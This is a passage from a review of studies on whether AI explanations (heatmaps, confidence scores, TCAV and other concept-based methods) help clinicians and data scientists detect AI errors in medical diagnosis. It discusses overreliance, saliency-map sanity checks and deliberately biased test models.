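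Smaller experiments have had broadly similar results. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when researchers added colour-coded saliency maps to the AI's predictions. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, breast ultrasound images to classify as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians diagnosed ten images without the AI, then ten more at each of four stages. The AI first gave only its diagnosis, then also the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally a location map with areas of high and low confidence.

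High confidence scores made these clinicians trust the AI more and follow it when it was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues report that, in what appears to be the same experiment, clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the drop.

A larger trial on brain scans had more encouraging results. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance,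 particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports some of its results. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. Someone who would get 80% of scans right alone would then get about 88% right. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, as does the neurosurgeons' rise to 88.5%, and it excludes the scans on which the AI was wrong. Participants rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone, but it did not make them significantly faster.

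### How often the AI is wrong

The brain-scan trial's main conclusion is that underreliance did more damage than overreliance, but this depends partly on the AI's error rate. The AI in the trial was right on 80% of the scans, so there were 40 chances to reject right advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. Rejecting 20% of the right advice would cause eight mistakes, while following 40% of the wrong advice would cause four. If the AI were right on only half of the scans, the same rates would cause five mistakes from rejecting right advice and ten from following wrong advice.

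The finding is still relevant to hospitals, since few would buy an AI that was wrong half the time. It also has some support from *Calibrating Reliance*, which reports simulations in six diagnostic settings where over 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and rejecting good advice had worse consequences. But an explanation that simply persuades doctors to follow the AI more often would do harm if the AI were poor, or if a good AI had started to fail on a new scanner.

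Some experiments include only correct AI advice, so anything that persuades experts to follow it appears to help them. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023), physicians reviewed eight cases with advice that experts had verified, so following every suggestion was the best they could do. Some of the X-rays had annotations showing where the condition was visible, and the researchers attributed the advice either to an AI or to a human radiologist. The experiment is good evidence that correct annotations help some physicians see an abnormality, but it didn't test whether they would notice an incorrect annotation.

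In studies that measure how people respond to wrong advice, heatmaps rarely seem to stop people from accepting it. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so the result reflects how radiologists respond to heatmaps in general, not the quality of one attribution method. Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies that found a benefit, the researchers had designed the explanations to make clinicians deliberate, for example by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

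### Who benefits

The 2023 X-ray study found that the annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* as a benefit for less experienced clinicians and no significant benefit for experienced ones. This makes sense if the annotations mainly show people where to look, because a radiologist has usually found the abnormality already, while an emergency physician may have missed it.

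But experience can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Senoner's experiment had worked for 13.5 years on average and still improved. Lung lesions are small and easy to overlook, and each radiologist had to read 50 X-rays in 35 minutes. Under time pressure, specialists may need a heatmap to show them where to look as much as novices do. They may also use it to dismiss their own suspicions, which would fit the fall in false alarms.

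A dermatology study in *Nature Medicine* gives little support to the idea that explanations in words suit trained clinicians better than heatmaps because words can state reasons. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study. The clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the laypeople, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best with the prediction alone. People also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

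### When experts disagree about the right answer

Experts in sleep medicine often disagree about what a recording shows, whereas a circuit board either works or doesn't. This disagreement makes it harder to tell whether an explanation has helped. Kraft and colleagues studied eight professional scorers, all with at least four years of experience, who look for arousals. These are brief disturbances of sleep that clinics count to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The scorers used an AI with and without explanations, either from the start or to check scoring they had already finished.

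The explained version used DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, to highlight the parts of each signal that contributed most to a suggestion. A chart showed which signals mattered most overall. The scorers also saw the model's confidence from moment to moment and the threshold above which it reported an arousal, so the study can't separate the effect of the attributions from that of the confidence scores.

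Its headline result is that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a final check. The measure behind this is the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of a scorer's marks that match the reference and *R* is the share of reference arousals that the scorer marked. Each condition used a different patient's recording. To allow for this, the researchers divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording:

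- With explanations, the scorers averaged 0.59 and the AI 0.66, a ratio of 0.90.
- Without explanations, the scorers averaged 0.52 and the AI 0.75, a ratio of 0.69.

The first ratio is 30% higher than the second, but the scorers' own F1 was only about 13% higher. The rest of the difference arises because the AI did worse on the recording used for the explained version. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), although the ratio was slightly higher. With eight people and one recording per condition, it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed to these differences.

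All these scores use annotations from the clinic that supplied the AI's training data as the reference. A second reference combined the clinic's annotations with the marks scorers had made without help. Against this reference, the scorers averaged 0.57 both alone and after checking their work with the AI. With the AI, they found more of the arousals but also added many false ones, and on average they could not reliably tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones. Agreement among the scorers was barely better than chance to begin with. The AI seems to have moved them towards one clinic's way of scoring, which might make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

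The chart of signals ranked abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing as the most important signals overall, although clinical guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The model might have been using breathing as a shortcut, or the ranking might have been an artefact, since Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of reference input could distort the attributions for some signals. A sleep scorer cannot tell from the chart which explanation is right.

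### Heatmaps compared with other explanations

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations look more promising than attributions. An example-based explanation might show the doctor similar past cases, or an altered version of the scan that would change the model's output. Eleven of the 51 studies used examples and six used concepts. The reviewers suggest that examples work better because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region.

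This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias. The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and the median study had ten. In the strongest study of examples, with 118 participants, altered images scored higher than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and such ratings don't establish that anyone would make better diagnoses. In another study, showing 16 clinicians similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

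In 2024 Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations pointed to what mattered in the individual image, while the others relied on prototypes, or typical examples. According to Kraft and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI with local explanations, and were largely unaware of the influence. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used prototypes to explain a model's estimates of a fetus's age from images. Adding the explanations brought no significant gain over showing the estimate alone, and some clinicians did worse with them.

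The most direct comparison of attributions with concepts comes from three small studies of prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a companion study with ten radiologists, the maps did not improve lesion detection. Seven radiologists who used an interactive concept-based system scored the scans more accurately, but the systems differed in other ways, so the concepts may not have caused the improvement.

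Three of the eight studies with a low risk of bias tested whether heatmaps or similar location maps improved diagnostic decisions, and none found an improvement. Two are the neurosurgeon and breast ultrasound experiments. In the third, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading real patients' chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. Senoner's experiment with 113 radiologists is not among the eight, and including it would make heatmaps look better. But of the participants in all these experiments, only the emergency physicians were treating patients at the time.

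### What experts say they want

Doctors generally say they want explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and stand-ins for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different output. But liking a mechanistic explanation in a diagnostic scenario is weak evidence that a physician could use an account of a network's internal parts.

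Preferences for existing tools are also a poor guide to performance. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical AI and found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, but also often increased mental effort and failed to match the way clinicians reason. Despite the mixed results, seven of the eight sleep scorers said they would adopt the explained system with few or no changes. Most also preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was faster, but the scorers' undercount of arousals was about 24 percentage points smaller when they scored the recording first and consulted the AI afterwards.

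Two more studies in the review suggest why asking clinicians for their views is not enough. In one, ten clinicians compared several explanation methods and preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but they followed 86% of the AI's predictions across all the formats, which the researchers took as a sign of uncritical acceptance. In the other, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Similarly, physicians in an eye-tracking study paid no more attention to a saliency map when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

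## How explanations have misled experts

One argument for giving doctors explanations is that they will notice when a model relies on the wrong thing and ignore its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make models transparent enough for clinicians to review their reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In several experiments, however, the explanations did not alert experts to a problem. Sometimes the experts misread an accurate heatmap. In other cases the heatmap had little to do with the model, or it looked normal although the answer was wrong. Training doctors to read heatmaps won't help if the heatmap doesn't describe the model.

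### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the argument in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

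The study used nine vignettes. Clinicians diagnosed the first two without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The next six came with a model's rating of each diagnosis. Three used a standard model, which the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and three used models they had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that the last vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with the AI's ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

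| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements about the three patients with biased ratings, so a fall of 11.3 points in accuracy is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heatmaps reduced the fall by 2.3 points, or about a fifth, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the fall or made it slightly worse.

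One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age from X-rays and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. On the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of a lung. Some clinicians who saw the highlighted bones still diagnosed pneumonia.

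This heatmap seems to have been faithful, since the model did use the bones. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". The clinician has to know that the bright areas show what the model relied on, not necessarily where the disease is. She then has to notice that these areas are bones, realise that bones are a poor guide to pneumonia, and conclude that she should disregard the rating. Nothing on the heatmap refers to age. A sentence such as "this rating depends mainly on the patient's age" would have made most of these steps unnecessary, but the trial didn't test such a sentence.

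### Data scientists misread explanations too

Doctors' lack of machine-learning training can't be the whole problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

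Five of the data scientists used SHAP attributions. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so a person can plot each effect as a curve. The researchers gave everyone a tutorial and then asked questions that pointed towards the faults, such as how age related to income.

| Fault or limitation | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit current predictions | 10 of 11 |
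| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education entered twice, which splits its importance between two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." treated as different jobs | 1 of 11 |

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, including when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy these models.

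Rich Caruana, whose team spotted the asthma problem in models of pneumonia risk, was one of the study's researchers. The study had no group that looked for the planted faults without a tool, so it doesn't show that explanations made the data scientists worse at finding them. It does weaken the case for simple models as a safeguard. The generalised additive model is simple enough for people to inspect, but the participants still had to look at the right curve and ask why it had a spike.

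### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Some heatmaps would mislead even a careful reader, because they hardly describe the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a randomisation test to find them:

1. Make a saliency map for a picture, such as a photograph of a bird, using a trained network.
2. Replace the learned numbers in the network's last layer with random ones and make the map again.
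3. Randomise the layer before that as well, and continue until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

By the end, the network can no longer recognise a bird, so a method whose map has barely changed fails the test.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures. A network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. A method that produced the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one could not be explaining how pictures relate to their correct labels. In medicine, this would be like getting the same heatmaps from a model whose training scans had random diagnoses as from one whose scans had correct diagnoses.

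Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It calculates gradients but discards the negative ones at each step back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

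Some other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, so its map is 0 wherever the image is black, whatever the network has learned. The outline of an object on a black background therefore survives even when the gradients are random. Randomising the network scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but a person could still make out the bird. So the fact that a heatmap falls on the object, which is probably what most people would check, is poor evidence that the heatmap describes the model.

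*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. On simple, purpose-built tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients, so the choice of tasks may partly explain its failure in 2018. Passing the test also shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that the map would help anyone spot a mistake.

### Heatmaps that look right when the model is wrong

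In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heatmaps can be used to spot a classifier's errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so a good way to spot errors would have been useful.

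The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

*E* = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

*E* is 1.5 if the chest covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the attribution, and 1 if the attribution is spread evenly over the whole image. For the convolutional network's Grad-CAM heatmaps, the median *E* was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct findings and false alarms.

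They also calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding would score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm. With a useless score, this would happen 50% of the time. The table shows the results for the convolutional network. Its confidence is how far its output was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Site | Heatmap concentration | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48.4% | 64.6% |
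| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The transformer's heatmaps scored between 52% and 54% at all three sites. Adding the heatmap score to an error detector based on confidence hardly helped either network. When the researchers calibrated the detector at the NIH, they could rule out a gain of more than 1.1 percentage points at any site.

In Hanoi, adding the heatmap score made the convolutional network's error detector 2.3 points worse. Among NIH findings of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be false alarms, whereas in Hanoi, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be correct. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from the different mix of findings at each site. A doctor who learned at one hospital which heatmaps to distrust could therefore be misled at another.

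Part of the reason heatmaps add so little is mathematical. The convolutional network ends by averaging each channel *A*<sub>*k*</sub> over its *Z* cells, multiplying the average by a learned weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, and adding the results to a constant *b*:

*y* = *b* + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> *A*<sub>*k*,*ij*</sub>

Apart from a constant factor, and before Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, each cell of the heatmap is

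*M*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *A*<sub>*k*,*ij*</sub>

The average of the heatmap *M* over all its cells is exactly *y* − *b*, the model's score minus the bias term. A heatmap with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 and another with 2, 2, 2 and 2 both average 2, so they correspond to the same score. The heatmap shows how the evidence for the score is distributed across the image, but it isn't an independent check on the score. Seeing where the evidence is doesn't necessarily expose a confident false alarm, because a false alarm usually rests on something in the chest, just as a correct finding does.

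Both networks' heatmaps passed the randomisation test, so these failures were not due to maps that didn't depend on the model. The study had no human readers, though, and its crude measure would score a heatmap over the wrong lung as highly as one over the correct lung, a difference that a radiologist might notice. A radiologist who rejected every finding with a misplaced heatmap would also reject many correct ones. On 520 confirmed findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's heatmap fell 57.5% of the time inside the area that radiologists had outlined. When other radiologists marked a point themselves, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. Doctors who often see misplaced heatmaps with correct diagnoses have some reason to ignore highlighted bones.

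A heatmap next to a reported finding also can't show which findings the model missed. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, because the threshold the researchers had set at the NIH did not suit the new hospital. Adjusting the threshold on local X-rays would address that directly.

A plausible explanation might also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 15% were medical students. The participants saw AI diagnoses of chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes around the suspected disease, written reports and chatbot conversations. For each kind, they saw one correct and one false diagnosis, and half of them trusted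 the false diagnoses.

Participants made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. But on a five-point scale, they rated heatmaps as less understandable (2.73) than no explanation (3.24), so the heatmaps may have confused them more than persuaded them. Even with their favourite format, a box combined with a written report (4.18), 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. This doesn't show that the format caused the mistakes. Each format was used for only two AI diagnoses, so one difficult X-ray could make a format look worse than it is.

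### Did the explanations cause the harm?

In the *JAMA* trial, most of the harm seems to have come from the biased ratings rather than the heatmaps. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points among clinicians who saw biased ratings without heatmaps, and by slightly less among those who also saw heatmaps. If the heatmaps had made the biased ratings more persuasive, accuracy should have fallen more in the second group.

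A later experiment by the same team supports this. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians similar vignettes and asked them to choose treatments. The clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw wrong AI scores without heatmaps. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), AI advice made participants more accurate, but the researchers found no significant difference between advice with and without explanations. Each participant group saw only one wrong recommendation among five patients, so that study is weak evidence about overreliance.

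The trial therefore shows that heatmaps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, but it gives little reason to think that heatmaps misled them further. This failure is still serious if a hospital relies on heatmaps as a safeguard, because it may test a model less thoroughly if it expects doctors to spot faults. Testing the model that was in effect detecting age on older patients without pneumonia would have quickly exposed the problem, which supports the argument for validation over explanation.

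### Other ways to reduce overreliance

Designers can make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. The sleep-scoring and dermatology studies suggest that the order matters, but neither shows that experts who decide first reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice.

Some studies use this procedure without testing it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors judged whether each of 20 X-rays showed a collapsed lung. They then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan. The study recorded how the annotation changed their plans, but no group saw the annotation before judging the X-rays, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

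Another option is to show how often the AI was right on similar past cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people recruited online, who predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000. The researchers grouped similar individuals using a decision tree trained to predict when the AI would be wrong. Participants saw the AI's accuracy for the individual's group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

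| What participants saw | Average share of 40 answers correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, after a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the confidence score and the record on similar people were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four.

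When the record on similar people was low, it cut the odds that participants followed wrong advice by about 45%, as intended, compared with people who saw only the AI's answer. But when the record was misleadingly high, it nearly doubled those odds, and confidence scores nearly tripled them. Someone who would otherwise follow such advice 75% of the time would follow it about 85% of the time with the record and about 89% with a confidence score, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Over all eight errors, neither the record nor confidence scores significantly reduced overreliance. The clearest benefit was that people followed correct advice more often.

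*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which shares several authors with the original experiment, applies these results to physicians. Its abstract describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in the original data, people were more likely to follow confident wrong advice when they saw the record than when they saw only the AI's answer. None of the participants in that experiment was recruited as a physician, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, while doctors often wait days for that feedback or never get it.

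Designers can also describe in words how the AI behaves on certain groups of cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that these descriptions improved overall accuracy on some tasks, but not on satellite images. Part of the gain came from people relying more on the AI in cases that had no description. That extra reliance could do harm if the descriptions leave out an important weakness.

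Hiding the AI's least reliable predictions can cause new mistakes. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues showed some participants the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they detected errors far better than a hospital could.

| For diagnoses with wrong or hidden predictions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
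|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient didn't have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient did have it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose scores they could still see. For patients with acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

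Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test these differences properly.

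## Explaining a model in the expert's own concepts

In the trial with biased models, a concept-based explanation could have shown clinicians that the model relied on age, instead of leaving them to infer it from highlighted bones. But this works only if the model relies on something people have a word for and whoever prepares the explanation thinks to test for it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) picture what people know and what a machine knows as two overlapping circles. For a model that looks for pneumonia on a single chest X-ray, "fluid in the lung" may lie in the overlap. "A scar that hasn't changed since last year" is a concept only the radiologist can apply, because the model never receives last year's scan. An unnamed pattern in the image's texture lies only in the model's circle.

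Suppose the fluid adds 0.2 to the score and the texture adds 0.6. An explanation in medical terms would include only the fluid. It would be true and easy to understand, but it would leave out three quarters of what drove the answer. A method might even label the texture as "fluid" because the two often occur together. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried, with limited success, to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into the concepts that machines and people share. They looked instead for concepts that only the machine had, so that they could teach them to people. By contrast, the two best-known concept methods both start from terms that people supply.

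### Measuring how much a concept matters

One of these methods is TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on a network that somebody has already trained. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
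2. Run them all through the network and save the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures' activations from the others.
4. Take the direction *v* that is perpendicular to this boundary, has length 1 and points towards the striped side.
5. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score rises when its activation moves slightly along *v*.
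6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative. If *h* is the zebra score as a function of the activation *a*, then

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where ∇*h*(*a*) lists the score's gradient for each number in the activation. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and the boundary between striped and random pictures is 0.6*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*a*<sub>2</sub> = 5. The direction *v* is then (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with gradient (1, 2), *S* is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.

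| Zebra photograph | Gradient | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| D | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| E | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every positive value were a thousand times smaller, so a concept can have a high score but a negligible effect. Like a saliency map made from gradients, the score also reflects only the effect of tiny changes.

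Any set of pictures produces a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. Removing the words showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. When 50 people recruited online looked at saliency maps of the same networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The participants didn't see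 the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores would have helped them.

The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs in a photograph of the retina, so Kim and colleagues could compare the concept scores with the doctors' rules. At level 4, the signs doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm labelled HMA also scored high, although doctors associate it with a higher level. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

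This is a good example of an expert finding a disagreement between a model and medical practice, but it is less clear that she found the cause of the errors. A high TCAV score means that HMA raised the model's score for level 1, which by itself would push cases towards level 1, not level 2. She also could not use TCAV to make the change she wanted, and the researchers did not test whether that change would have improved the grading.

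### The examples can change the explanation

The direction *v* depends on the pictures that define the concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled pictures. A simple method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and by plaything and road with the other.

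For TCAV, they learned one direction from each collection for each of 32 concepts and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.078, so the two directions for a concept such as "ceiling" or "box" had little in common. Most directions could still be used to identify their concept well in the collection they came from, so a researcher with only one collection would have seen no sign of this mismatch.

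Directions with low similarity can give the same TCAV score, but they can easily give different ones. If another set of striped pictures had given the direction (0.8, −0.6), the five zebra photographs would have had *S* values of −0.4, −2.0, 1.0, 2.0 and −0.6, and the TCAV score would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The significance test that Kim and colleagues use might not detect this, because it varies the random pictures and keeps the striped ones fixed.

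Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. They admit this is hard because few large datasets have concept labels. A hospital could at least define "fluid in the lung" with several separate sets of its own scans and check that the scores agree.

They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the answers they were supposed to explain. One method explained the answer "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore recognise a bathroom without first recognising a toilet. They suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer. This would make explanations more credible but could exclude the subtle signs that a specialist most wants to ask about.

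### An explanation that gastroenterologists liked

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed TCAV scores to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. The model classified images from inside the gut as normal or abnormal. The researchers tested two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument", and used 20 pairs of example sets for each to make the results less dependent on the choice of examples.

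"Polyp" had a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, while "instrument" was not significant. Doctors would expect this, since an instrument in view is not a sign of health or disease. The gastroenterologists generally received the scores well, and one found them useful for checking that the model was using the right patterns.

But the model did respond to instruments. When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose slightly on normal ones. The model seems to have used instruments as a sign that an image was normal. TCAV had failed to detect this shortcut, which could cause the model to miss disease, and its scores looked reassuring because they matched what made medical sense.

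The perfect scores for "polyp" are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers examined the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, a standard image network. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow that layer, so the gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score for any one direction can only be 0 or 1.

Another method, concept relevance propagation, did suggest that instruments mattered. It traces the output back through individual channels and draws a separate heatmap for each concept. But only two of the five doctors had a positive impression of these heatmaps, compared with three each for Grad-CAM and TCAV, and several thought the extra information could be a barrier in the clinic. One preferred no explanations during procedures. The doctors' answers were divided, although Ud Din and colleagues appear to count this study as one in which clinicians preferred concept-based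 explanations. Storås and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not ready for clinical use and would be more useful to developers.

### Models that predict the concepts first

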